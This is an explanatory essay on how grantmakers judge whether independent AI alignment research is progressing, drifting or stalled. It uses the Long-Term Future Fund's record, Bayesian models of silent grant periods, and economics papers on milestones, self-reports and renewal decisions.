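# Telling productive independent alignment research from drift and stalled projects

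## Independent alignment research and how it is paid for

Alignment research covers how to build and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar definition. Much of the work happens inside AI companies, universities and non-profit research groups. Independent alignment researchers are paid by grants and are not employed by any laboratory, university or research organisation.

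Independent alignment researchers often work alone, and some publish little for months or years. The grantmaker then has to decide, usually with little evidence, whether a project is merely slow, has drifted from its question or has stalled, and whether to keep funding it.

### The work and the people who do it

An independent alignment researcher's daily work depends on the problem. In early 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported many independent researchers, awarded one researcher $16,300 for four months of looking inside GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, for patterns of internal activity that a person can interpret. It awarded another $30,000 for six months on formal alignment and agent foundations, roughly the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Interpretability work involves writing and running code, studying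 plots, and sometimes finding that a striking pattern came from a bug. Agent foundations work involves writing definitions, most of which soon fail when tested against examples. Both kinds of researcher also read a lot, argue with colleagues on calls and forums, and eventually apply for the next grant. They set their own tasks, with no colleagues nearby to ask about their progress.

Some people choose independent research because they have an idea that no organisation would hire them to pursue, or because they are leaving physics or software and need a few paid months to find out whether they are any good at alignment. Others would take a job if they could get one. Thomas Larsen, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, recommended a grant for one applicant but urged him to apply to research organisations too. Larsen thought people generally get more done at organisations, but that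 the applicant would probably not get in, given the competition. Training programmes also produce independent researchers. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for some weeks, leads less naturally to a managed position than an internship at an organisation would, and many of its fellows went on to Long-Term Future Fund grants for independent projects.

### The usual grant

The usual grant is a stipend that covers living costs during some months to a year of research. A typical case in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) is $60,000 to Adam Shimi for a year of independent work. Sums vary widely with seniority and place. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research, and it also made six-month awards of $15,000. The fund paid for conferences and young organisations too. Across all its grants, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, count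 327 worth $12.16 million over sixteen months, an average of about $37,000. Over the next eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues count 141 worth $5.36 million, an average of about $38,000.

The fund's managers commonly set a stipend by starting from 70% of what they thought the person would earn for similar work in industry. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, explained that a much lower stipend would lose talented people to industry, while a much higher one would attract people who expected light supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress. Grantees also have less security than employees and go without things an employer provides, such as health insurance, an office and operations support.

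### Who pays in late 2026

On 11 August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they were closing it. The same day EA Funds, the effective altruism grantmaking programme that housed it, announced a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. The forum topic page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) lists both posts under that date. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total.

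In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh (2026), the fund's outgoing head, gives several reasons for closing it. Few others made grants for AI safety in 2017, but several high-volume programmes now do. The fund's managers have other work that they think matters more. Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmaking lets people develop deep views of a field, because grantmakers spend so little time doing the technical work themselves.

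Another reason is that grants to individuals, such as independent researchers, were among the unusual grants that caused legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds. Parikh found that these unusual grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk, and that he was letting the charity's operational limits shape which grants he would consider. He adds that grants to individuals remain within the new fund's scope and that the charity is working on these problems. Still, a lone researcher is awkward for a charity to fund, even when the research is going well.

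About $2.8 million of the remaining balance goes to existing applicants and other projects aimed at the long-run future. Much of it will pass through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders choose evaluators to trust and split the cost of grants they agree on. Parikh expects the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and further rounds to follow about every three months. Individuals can apply. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, is a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, whose managers round it to about $1 million. That would last roughly two months at the old fund's 2023–24 rate of spending, and the new fund's managers are raising more.

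EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a fund that is always open to applications, accepts individuals and typically grants $10,000 to $150,000. It has full-time staff, whereas its predecessor relied largely on people who spent most of their time on other work. Nobody outside the fund has yet assessed the staff's judgement. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot apply its evaluation of the old fund to a new team, and that it will evaluate the new fund in early 2027. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which Giving What We Can also relied on, is closing too.

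For a researcher in the middle of a long project, the change of staff may matter more than the change in funding. Parikh withheld the old name from the new team because he thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. Those people knew what a grantee had promised and why they had believed it. Parikh will advise the new fund, and some of his colleagues will take part in Lightcone Commons, so some of that knowledge will remain available. But a grantee whose money runs out this winter may well have to ask strangers for more.

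Independent researchers can also get funding through Manifund, a website that gives budgets to individual experts, known as regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors up to mid-2026, worth a total of $5.1 million. Many were for a few thousand dollars or less.

AISI's Alignment Project is larger, with £27 million in total from its backers. It chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and independent teams could apply for up to £1 million. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although an earlier announcement had promised another round for the summer. The research organisation FAR.AI also funds independent researchers, but according to its undated page *Grantmaking*, only people nominated by experts are eligible because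 FAR.AI has limited capacity to evaluate applications.

### What a grant can produce

The easiest outputs to recognise are papers, research forum posts, working code and mathematical proofs. A documented negative result, which describes a failed approach in enough detail to save the next person from trying it, is also an output. Negative results are easy to undervalue because the projects that produce them have failed in the ordinary sense.

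Some research output is illegible, meaning that the results are real but an outsider cannot find or assess them. Examples include private notes, unpublished proofs, and advice that stops a colleague from running a bad experiment. Published work can be illegible too. In 2023 Habryka recommended $100,000 towards two years of Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of alignment based on learning theory. Her posts were public, but he could not judge them directly. He wrote that he had engaged relatively little with the central agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way, so he relied on good references and on the quality of her remarks in other discussions.

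### Three projects at month six

A productive project is changing what is known about its question. Drift is continued work that has moved away, without a stated reason, from the question that justified the grant. A stalled project is one on which effort or spending continues but no longer changes what is known about the question. These definitions don't depend on how hard the researcher works or how much the researcher has published.

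Three hypothetical researchers, Ruth, Farid and Jonas, each have a twelve-month stipend. Each posted a research plan on a forum in month two and has published nothing since. In month six, each sends the funder a similar note, sincerely reporting that the problem is harder than expected, that there is progress, and that a write-up should follow before the money runs out.

Ruth's project is productive throughout, including the months when she has nothing to show. She wants to know whether a lie detector built on a language model's internal activity still works after the model is trained further. By month six she has thrown away four versions of the experiment and learned something from each. One detector responded to sentence length, and another worked only on statements about geography. She now knows which test would settle the question. She runs it in month nine, the detector fails, and in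 month eleven she publishes the negative result with her code.

Farid has a grant to develop a precise definition of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In month three he writes a small program to collect the definitions other people have proposed. By month six he spends most of each week improving the program. At the end of the year it is a decent search tool with forty users, but he understands corrigibility no better than he did in the spring. This is drift, even though the tool is useful, because he kept working on the program without ever deciding to change projects. If he had told his funder in month four that the definition looked hopeless and the tool was worth more, the same work would have been a change of plan.

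Jonas is trying to prove that a certain training method cannot reward deception. The proof depends on one intermediate step. By month six he has tried to prove that step in five ways, and each attempt has failed at the same point. He works longer hours than either of the others. In the second half of the year he tries three more variants, which also fail there. He never asks whether the step might be false. At month twelve he can write nothing about his question that he could not have written in month four, so the project has stalled.

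A visitor in month six would find folders of failed attempts on both Ruth's computer and Jonas's. Ruth's failures were changing what she would try next and Jonas's were not, but only a visitor who knew the problem well would notice. The funder, who has one forum post and one hopeful note for each person, cannot tell the three apart.

### Terms of a grant, and two ways of being wrong

Funders can monitor a project more closely in a few ways. A milestone is a dated result or decision that the funder and researcher agree on in advance to check progress against. In the first round of the Alignment Project, AISI paid grantees monthly in arrears once they had submitted a milestone-based report, and could make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. That arrangement probably suits a university group better than an individual who has rent to pay. A lighter option is a check-in, which is a conversation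 or short report during the grant.

When a grant ends, the funder decides whether to renew it, which means giving the same person a further grant for the same or a continuing line of work. A funder who declines may offer a tie-off grant, a final, limited payment that gives the researcher time to finish or to find other work.

Many funders in this field also practise hits-based giving: they fund many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. The Transformative AI Fund's managers expect most of their grants to return little or nothing. This makes renewal decisions harder to judge, because a project's failure after renewal is weak evidence that renewing it was a mistake. Suppose another year costs $50,000 and success would be worth $1 million to the field. Renewal is then a good bet whenever the chance of success is above 5%. A funder who renews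 projects with a 10% chance is deciding sensibly, even though about nine in ten of them will fail. Nobody can put a reliable price on an alignment result, so the real threshold is a matter of opinion.

A funder can mistakenly end a project that would have succeeded slowly. The researcher immediately loses income and may lose a career in the field, and a tie-off grant offsets only part of that loss. Everyone who would have used the result also loses out, without knowing it. The funder loses very little that anyone could trace, because its accounts don't show results that never arrived.

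The opposite error is renewing a project that will fail, which wastes donors' money and can take funding from another applicant. Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19.3% of applications in the year to March 2024. In mid-2023, when the fund was short of money, its managers had put on hold about 40% of the grants that cleared their own bar. At such times, funding Jonas for another year means not funding someone else. Jonas also loses that year, because he spends it on the same step of the same proof.

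## What a silent year should tell a funder

A funder who hears nothing for a year has learned something. How much depends on how quickly a good project of that kind would have produced a result. Economists use a simple model for this. A project is either viable, meaning that it will yield a visible result if someone funds it for long enough, or it is not, and then no amount of money will help. A documented negative result counts as a visible result. Before the grant starts, the funder puts the chance that the project is viable at p. A viable project yields its result at a steady rate of r per month, so it stays silent for t months with probability exp(−rt). A project that is not viable stays silent for certain. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the project is viable after t silent months is:

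p·exp(−rt) / (p·exp(−rt) + 1 − p)

This example uses p = 0.3 and t = 12 to compare a fast type of project, with r = 0.15, and a slow type, with r = 0.03. A viable fast project takes about seven months on average, and a viable slow one about 33. These numbers and those in the examples that follow are illustrative.

If a funder has 1,000 fast projects and 300 are viable, about 250 of the viable ones will produce a result within a year. The other 50 will be silent, as will the 700 that aren't viable, so a silent project has about a 0.07 chance of being viable. If the 1,000 projects are slow and 300 are again viable, only about 91 will produce a result in the year. That leaves 209 viable projects among 909 silent ones, a chance of about 0.23. It would take five silent years for the chance for a slow project to fall to 0.07.

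### Renewal or a fresh start

A funder with limited money also needs to compare renewing the silent project with other uses of the money. The natural alternative is a new project of the same type, which still has the original 0.3 chance of being viable.

| | Fast type (r = 0.15) | Slow type (r = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project is viable after 12 silent months | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Chance of a result in the next 12 months if renewed | 0.06 | 0.07 |
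| Chance of a result in 12 months from a fresh project | 0.25 | 0.09 |

A silent year is a strong reason to replace a fast project but a weak reason to replace a slow one. The two renewals are almost equally promising, but replacing the silent fast project makes a result in the coming year more than four times as likely. Replacing the silent slow project makes it about 30% more likely, and a newcomer who spends the first few months reading could easily lose that advantage.

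A silent year may not be a reason to stop funding altogether. Both silent projects are just above the 5% chance of success that justifies spending $50,000 on a year of work for a result worth $1 million. A fund with money to spare could sensibly renew both, but one that is turning away good applicants, as the Long-Term Future Fund was in mid-2023, should not renew the fast project.

### How fast do alignment results arrive?

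Nobody appears to have measured r for alignment research, and evidence from other fields varies enormously. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collects conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with data from 2014 and an update in 2020. The time to proof for a notable conjecture is roughly exponential, as in the model, with a half-life of about 100 years, or r of about 0.0006 per month. At that rate, a silent year would lower the funder's estimate only from 0.3 to 0.299.

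AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the figure. One may be that a conjecture proved within months rarely becomes famous. The figure also reflects the combined work of all the world's mathematicians, so the rate for one person on a stipend would be lower still.

At the other extreme, the forum post *[Link] Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who made little progress for over a year, changed how he approached uncertain projects, and then finished one every four months on average, a rate of 0.25 per month. This is one person's account of his own work, and he says that other changes helped too. But if it is roughly right, r depends on how a researcher works as well as on the problem, and it can change partway through a grant.

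AI tools may also be changing the rate of output. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Paul Erdős's problems, as saying that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". If the same holds for more mathematical alignment research, a rate estimated from 2023 grants would be too low for 2026, and a silent year would be stronger evidence of trouble than those grants suggest.

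A funder who does not know the rate can use the formula by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose a project is equally likely to be fast or slow. After twelve silent months, the chance that it is viable is about 16%, and if it is viable, there is about an 80% chance that it is slow. So the silence gives some support to a researcher who says "this is a slower problem than I thought." But renewing the project gives about a 6% chance of a result next year, while funding a fresh one gives about 17%. Not knowing the rate doesn't make renewal the better choice, because the fresh project might turn out to be fast.

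The steady rate is an assumption, and it fits work done in steps poorly. With a constant r, a viable project that has run for eleven months is no closer to its result than it was on the first day. Jonas's proof and Ruth's series of experiments don't work like that. Suppose a fast project instead needs two consecutive steps, each averaging a bit over three months, so that the total average is unchanged. After three silent months the chance of viability is 0.25, compared with 0.21 under the constant rate. After twelve it is 0.05, compared with 0.07. When work has stages, silence is weaker evidence against viability in the early months and stronger evidence later, which is a reason not to judge a project at month three.

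### Milestones and hopeful notes

The funder of the slow project can learn more than silence alone would show if the project has an intermediate milestone at month twelve, such as a decision between two definitions. Suppose that 70% of viable projects and 30% of the others meet it. Meeting the milestone then raises the chance that the project is viable from 0.23 to 0.41, and missing it lowers the chance to 0.11.

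Suppose instead that the funder has only a self-report, and that researchers report favourably on 90% of viable projects and, mostly in good faith, on 80% of the others. A favourable report then raises the chance that the project is viable from 0.23 to 0.25.

The weight of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between its two percentages. A met milestone is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely from a viable project as from one that isn't viable, while a favourable report is only 90/80, or 1.125, times as likely. For the slow project, this difference decides the renewal. A fresh slow project has a 0.09 chance of a result next year, and a renewed one has about 0.12 if it met its milestone but only about 0.08 if it received a favourable report. For the fast project, even a met milestone doesn't justify renewal, because it raises the chance to only 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a fresh project.

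Frequent notes don't solve the problem, because the same person writes them all with the same hopes and blind spots. Twelve favourable monthly notes may together be little more evidence than one, but a funder who treated each as separate evidence would raise their estimate from 0.23 to 0.55.

By contrast, when a researcher admits that the project is going badly, the chance falls to 0.13 on the same assumptions, almost as far as it does after a missed milestone. Such reports are rare, about one in six here. A funder should take them seriously, but one who responds by cutting people off will soon stop receiving them.

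This reasoning works only if a project could plausibly either meet or miss the milestone. If the milestone is "write up preliminary thoughts", nearly everybody meets it, and meeting it is no better evidence than the hopeful note. If it is so ambitious that even viable projects usually miss it, missing it means little. The 70% and 30% are guesses, and a funder could replace them with real figures only by recording which past grantees met which milestones and what became of their projects.

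### Why silence cannot reveal drift

The formula can identify projects that have probably stalled, because a project's chance of being viable falls with each month that passes without a result, but it can't detect drift because it assumes the research question stays the same. A funder who counts any visible output as a result would mark Farid's project as a success because of his search tool. A funder who counts only definitions of corrigibility would see twelve months without a result, just as with Jonas, and would learn nothing about Farid's change of direction.

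To detect drift, the funder has to look at what the work contains. Three sorts of evidence help, and all are easy to record during the project but hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards.

Dated predictions are probably the most useful. Suppose Jonas had written before each of his five attempts that it had an even chance of working. If his estimates were right and the attempts were independent, the probability of five failures would have been about 3%. Either he is badly overconfident or the attempts share an obstacle, and in both cases he should ask whether the step is false. For Farid, the warning would have been that he stopped making predictions about corrigibility and made them only about the program.

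A list of the routes each person has ruled out, with reasons, would distinguish Ruth from Jonas at month six. Ruth would have a different reason for discarding each version of her experiment, and each entry would change what she tries next, while Jonas would have the same reason five times. The list would also show Farid's drift, because he has no routes to enter after month three.

The remaining evidence is a dated note that the researcher writes at each change of direction. Research often ought to leave its original question, and a funder who penalized every change would get researchers who follow their plans and discover little. The note lets the funder tell a deliberate change from drift, if it gives reasons that someone could dispute. The date matters almost as much as the reasons, because a fluent researcher can invent reasons afterwards.

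### When the researcher controls the money

So far we have assumed that the researcher works as promised. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, drop that assumption. As before, the project is good or bad, a bad one never succeeds, and each silent period of funded work makes it look worse, by the same formula. But the researcher has no money of her own and can spend the funder's on herself or, equivalently, put in less effort. Bergemann and Hege mainly have venture capital in mind, but they also mention research foundations deciding whether to renew grants.

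A researcher may be tempted to divert the money because success ends her funding. If she diverts it, nobody learns anything about the project, so it remains just as promising as before and she can ask for another round.

Without this temptation, the right policy would be to fund the project until a month's funding exceeds the chance of a result that month times the result's value. If funding costs $50,000 a year and a result is worth $1 million, the funder should drop the slow project once its chance of viability falls below about 0.14, which takes 33 silent months. The fast project produces more evidence per dollar, so the funder should keep it until that chance falls below 0.03, which takes 18 silent months.

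When the researcher could take the money for herself, the expected value of the result has to cover the money twice. It must satisfy the funder, and the researcher's own share must be worth at least as much to her as taking the money. Bergemann and Hege show that funding then certainly stops by the time the chance of viability falls to double the efficient level, even with only one period left to consider. In the example, this shortens the slow project far more than the fast one. The slow project's threshold rises to 0.28, so if it started at 0.3, it stops after less than four months of funded work instead of the efficient 33. The fast project stops after 13 months instead of 18.

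In the 2001 model, a funder who can see what the researcher does surprisingly does worse than one who can't. If the funder sees that the researcher diverted the money, both know that the project is still untested and worth funding, so a threat to stop isn't credible. A funder who can't see becomes less optimistic about the project after every silent period, whatever the researcher did, and this in effect commits the funder to stopping eventually. Bergemann and Hege conclude that unobserved funding is better for the project overall, although it lets the researcher exploit what only she knows. In the journal version, Bergemann and Hege (2005) present the choice as a trade-off, which seems the safer lesson. The funder doesn't give advice during check-ins in either version, but for a lone researcher advice may be the main reason to have them.

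Alignment grants break several of the model's assumptions. A researcher on a stipend gets no contractual share of a result's value, so the funder can't adjust that share to reward honest work. Many grantees want the answer more than the money, which weakens the temptation. In the model everybody recognises success at once, while funders may argue for years about whether an alignment result is correct or matters. Jonas isn't diverting anything either, since he works longer hours than the others. But as in the model, his income stops if he admits the proof is hopeless. Bergemann and Hege note that researchers may withhold bad news out of overconfidence or a wish to prolong the search, and a funder can't tell from outside which it is.

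### Reports from someone with a stake in the answer

A funder may have reason to ask for reports even if the researcher gains by sounding hopeful. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, find that even an unverifiable report can be useful when a claim of progress has consequences. They acknowledge that people misreport, citing a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

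Green and Taylor model a two-stage project in which everyone can see when the second stage is complete, but only the researcher can see when the first is. In the best contract, the funder guarantees money up to a soft deadline, then asks whether the first stage is done. If the researcher says yes, they get a fairly short, hard deadline to finish. If they say no, they go on probation, and the funder may end the project at random at any time until they report progress. Lying is unattractive because a researcher who falsely says yes will probably miss the hard deadline. Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains by making reports slightly burdensome to submit, so a small amount of paperwork can be worth having.

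Everyone in this model knows from the start that the project can succeed, but the funder of an alignment project doesn't know whether it can. The hard deadline also can't reveal who has failed to deliver unless the final result is plain to see.

Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, restores doubt about whether the project is good and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, a researcher may privately find proof that the project is good before it succeeds. A researcher who reported the proof would need less persuading to work, so the funder could offer a smaller success bonus. Expecting this, the researcher keeps quiet. The funder does best by ignoring reports when setting pay and publishing a schedule of success bonuses that depends only on time. The bonuses rise during a research stage and then drop to a level at which only researchers who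 have found the proof will continue, so the funder doesn't need reports to separate them from the rest.

Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether a grant continues but generally fixes each year's amount at the start. Independent alignment grants also fix the amount, but they lack the bonuses that separate researchers with findings from those without, so a stipend attracts both equally. Li's researchers hide good news to protect their pay, whereas a researcher seeking renewal gains by exaggerating it. A funder in this field should therefore worry more about inflated reports than the model implies.

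A milestone that both sides can see avoids much of this, and its timing is informative too. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) studies a project whose first stage is easier to complete if the project is good, but can be completed even if it is bad. An early success earns the researcher a longer deadline for the second stage. After a late success, the funder may continue the project with somebody else. That is rarely practical when the project is one person's private theory. The illustrative 70% and 30% don't account for timing, and a funder should give more credit for a milestone met in month four than for the same one met in month twelve.

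### Several researchers on one question

One independent researcher's attempt can save another from having to try the same thing. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models several players who each divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one. ("Bandit" is an old name for a slot machine.) The risky option is either good for all players, in which case it pays out repeatedly at random times, or bad for all of them, in which case it never pays. While no payoff arrives, the players' belief that the risky option is good falls by the same formula, and it falls faster when more players are trying it.

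Because a good option keeps yielding results, patience is worth more than in Bergemann and Hege's model, where a single success ends the project. Suppose a good risky option yields four times as much as the safe one, results arrive at a rate of 0.03 a month, and players discount the future at 5% a year. Someone who looked only at immediate payoffs would give up when the chance that the option is good fell to 0.25, but a lone player does best to continue until it falls to about 0.04. So it matters a good deal whether a first alignment result would settle a question or lead to further results.

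Five players acting as a team should continue until the chance is below 0.01, because all five benefit from a success. When they act separately, each would like the others to do the searching, and if all five behave alike they stop for good at 0.04, the same point as a lone player. The same may be true of funders, who would each benefit if another fund paid for the long shot.

Keller and colleagues assume that all players see one another's actions and results. This assumption fits alignment research poorly. Jonas's failed attempts are in a folder on his own computer, and somebody elsewhere may be starting on the same step this month. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) adapts the model so that players must pay to exchange, obtain or give information, which better fits a situation where writing up a failed attempt takes two weeks and earns little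 credit. The model's safe option is also missing, because a funder who gives up on one project usually puts the money into another that might fail too.

### Paying for early failure

In Bergemann and Hege's model, the researcher chooses between working and not working. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) also lets the researcher work hard at something safe, a choice that matters more for drift. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each, the researcher can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or explore a new method with an unknown chance. The new method is initially less likely to succeed, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one. The funder sees only successes and failures, and pay can't be negative.

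Trying a new method can be worthwhile even when it is less likely to succeed at first than the conventional one. If the conventional method succeeds half the time, and a first success with the new method would raise its expected chance to 0.8, the new method is worth trying whenever its initial chance is above about 0.38. This assumes the researcher returns to the conventional method if the new one fails.

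Ordinary performance pay discourages exploration, because a researcher who needs an early success will pick the conventional method. To encourage exploration, the funder in Manso's model pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second, so a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The funder pays for early failure itself only when the conventional method is tempting and exploration is radical, meaning roughly that an early failure is a stronger sign of exploring than two successes would be.

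The threat of ending support discourages shirking, but it also pushes a diligent researcher towards safe work. The funder should stop sooner than the project's prospects alone would justify if shirking is the main danger, and later if safe work is. Timely feedback is essential because a researcher who doesn't know that the first attempt failed can't change course.

A funder's renewal rule can lead even careful researchers to drift. If a funder announces that twelve silent months will usually end a grant, a search tool with forty users protects a researcher's funding better than an unfinished definition does. A renewal rule based on silence alone would end some stalled projects but encourage other researchers to drift.

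Economists have tested Manso's predictions on laboratory subjects and on biologists, but his model requires two things that alignment funders often lack. Someone must be able to tell success from failure at the end of each period, which is hard when the output is illegible, and the funder must be able to make a long-term promise. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can't reproduce the best contract for exploration, and in some cases can't induce exploration at all. A typical independent grant lasts a year or less, with no promise of renewal. A tie-off grant softens an early failure a little, as severance pay does in Manso's account of executives, but it doesn't reward later success. A grantee can't count on an informal promise of patience either, because the people who made it may have left before the second year begins, as grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund found in August 2026.

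## How funders check on grantees and decide renewals

For much of its history, the Long-Term Future Fund learned how a grant had gone when the grantee applied for another. In 2019 a reader asked whether the fund planned to follow up on its grants, and what success would look like for each one. A manager replied that proper follow-up required continuous contact with grantees, and that none of the managers had time for it. Instead, they planned to look closely at a past grant when the same person reapplied. The manager expected this to cover a good share of grantees, and thought evaluators would take more care when a funding decision depended on their findings.

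This method gives a skewed picture because the people who reapply are not a random sample. Suppose 40 of 100 grants went well, and 60% of the successful grantees ask for more money but only 20% of the others do. The fund then looks closely at 36 grants and finds that two-thirds went well. The fund could instead underestimate its success rate if successful grantees mostly find jobs and never reapply. In both cases it hears little from people who quietly gave up. The review also comes after the money is spent, which is too late for someone like Farid, who needed a conversation in month four.

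### A higher bar for the second grant

In December 2020 Adam Gleave, then one of the managers, said the fund was happy to renew a grant when the grantee had made strong progress and independent work was still the best option for that person. His two examples from the latest round were Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and Joe Collman. But he expected most grants to individuals to be one-offs, because many paid for a career change or a single project. He also said the bar for a renewal tended to be higher than for a first grant. In keeping with hits-based giving, the fund would take a risk on a first grant, but it didn't want to pay again for a project that clearly wasn't working.

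That reason explains why fewer renewals would pass, but not why funders would set a higher bar for them. If a renewal and a first grant offer the same chance of the same result for the same money, a funder has no obvious reason to prefer the newcomer, except perhaps that a first grant also buys information about the person. Gleave made a version of this point. Employers avoid unusual candidates because firing people hurts morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. A fund can pay such a person to work alone for a while and build a portfolio that an employer can judge, but a second year adds less to that portfolio.

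So a higher bar for renewal makes sense when the grant is a trial of a newcomer, but it could do real damage when the research problem is slow. In the earlier example, a slow project that has been silent for a year is already a slightly worse bet than a new one, and a funder who also raised the bar would refuse nearly every such renewal.

A former manager, replying to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), described the opposite tendency. The managers had so little time that they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, which made applicants they already knew much more likely to get money. Everyone who asks for a renewal is already known to somebody at the fund. Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, gives totals that don't separate renewals from first grants, so an outsider can't tell from them which tendency was stronger.

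The managers also disagreed about how long anyone should work alone. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He said others worried more about perverse incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers. A commenter objected that AI safety jobs were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence of a person's ability. Bergal agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work.

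Gleave largely conceded the point about competition. He had seen extremely talented people rejected by AI doctoral programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. He was glad to fund people until they became employable, but he didn't want a large fraction of the field to work alone permanently, because organisations provide structure and mentors. He might have changed his mind if there had been flourishing communities of independent researchers. The commenter replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors either.

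The disagreement continued in a later exchange about a 2021 evaluation of the fund's past grants. One manager called independent research a trap for certain people that could waste their talent and leave them with bad experiences, though he also expected many great things to come out of it. Given this disagreement, the outcome of a renewal request could depend on who read it.

### Hundreds of grants, a few hours a week

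By 2023, usually only one manager evaluated each application, and Bergal gave it a second look. Bergal reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Applications had roughly quadrupled, and the number of grants that somebody might have followed up on had grown almost eightfold.

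The managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund, alongside other jobs, and Bergal suspected that the hours were falling. EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. A generous estimate of ten managers working five hours a week gives about 2,600 hours a year, or three hours for each of the 878 applications if the managers did nothing else. An hour-long call every quarter with each of 263 grantees would take up 40% of that time.

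Managers also left often. Bergal names five who left during her time at the fund, three of whom had also joined in that time. The remaining managers talked with each other less, and she says the fund turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". A renewal application could easily go to a manager who had never seen the original proposal and had no colleague who remembered it.

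Bergal made two changes to save time and attract better grants. She stopped requiring detailed payout reports, in which managers explained their decisions, and she let grantees opt out of public reporting. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. She still thinks both changes were worthwhile, because she values additional good grants more than what the public learns from reports. But the reports were one of the few ways for outsiders to learn what a grant had produced, and a fund that stops writing them also loses a record for its future managers.

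### From progress reports to published outcomes

The fund later resumed its payout reports. In the one for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues describe a handful of grants at length and say what came of some of them. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, where he did technical research to support AI governance. He told the fund in a progress report that the money had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He had several new publications and offers from four of the six doctoral programmes he had applied to, and he was able to finish in March instead of June. The fund published this as the grant's outcome.

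The account is a self-report, but others could check most of it, so it is much stronger evidence than a note saying that there has been progress. Nobody can check how much Mukobi would have done without the grant, which a funder choosing between him and another applicant would also want to know.

Joshua Clymer's grant had a clearer result. He received $1,500 to rent computing power and test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They mostly did not, which was disappointing for anyone who had hoped to align AI systems that way, but the field learned from the grant because he published a paper and a benchmark (a standard set of tests).

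A funder may be unsure how valuable a grant was even after the work is published. Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months of building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. In discussing the grant, Linchuan Zhang and colleagues assessed work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. Zhang, the lead author, thought that work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and the AI company Anthropic was among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft and strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's work gave others enough evidence to build on and the independent work did not. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it.

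A funder who compared that grant's purpose with its output would also notice the change of subject. The funder couldn't tell whether this was drift or a deliberate change unless the researcher gave reasons for it and dated them.

In the same payout report, the fund renewed its support for Robert Miles with $121,575, including a $71,000 stipend, although he had published no new videos on his channel in the previous year. (He then released a long one that partly explained the gap.) Zhang and colleagues counted the low output against him. They renewed because his earlier videos were very good and typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, and because he was asking for much less than he could earn elsewhere. Miles had already shown that he could do the work, so the gap left doubts only about his pace. Few alignment theorists have a record that funders can judge so easily.

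Some renewals depend on one fund manager's enthusiasm. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering the field, received $99,330 to continue its work. The manager who led the evaluation strongly supported the grant, but two others who looked at it in detail doubted that it met the fund's bar. It passed on a vote. The fund generally leaned towards approving grants when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that this would find more very successful projects than relying on consensus. This is a reasonable way to choose first grants, but it also means that a grantee's chance of renewal may drop sharply when one manager leaves, even if the work hasn't changed.

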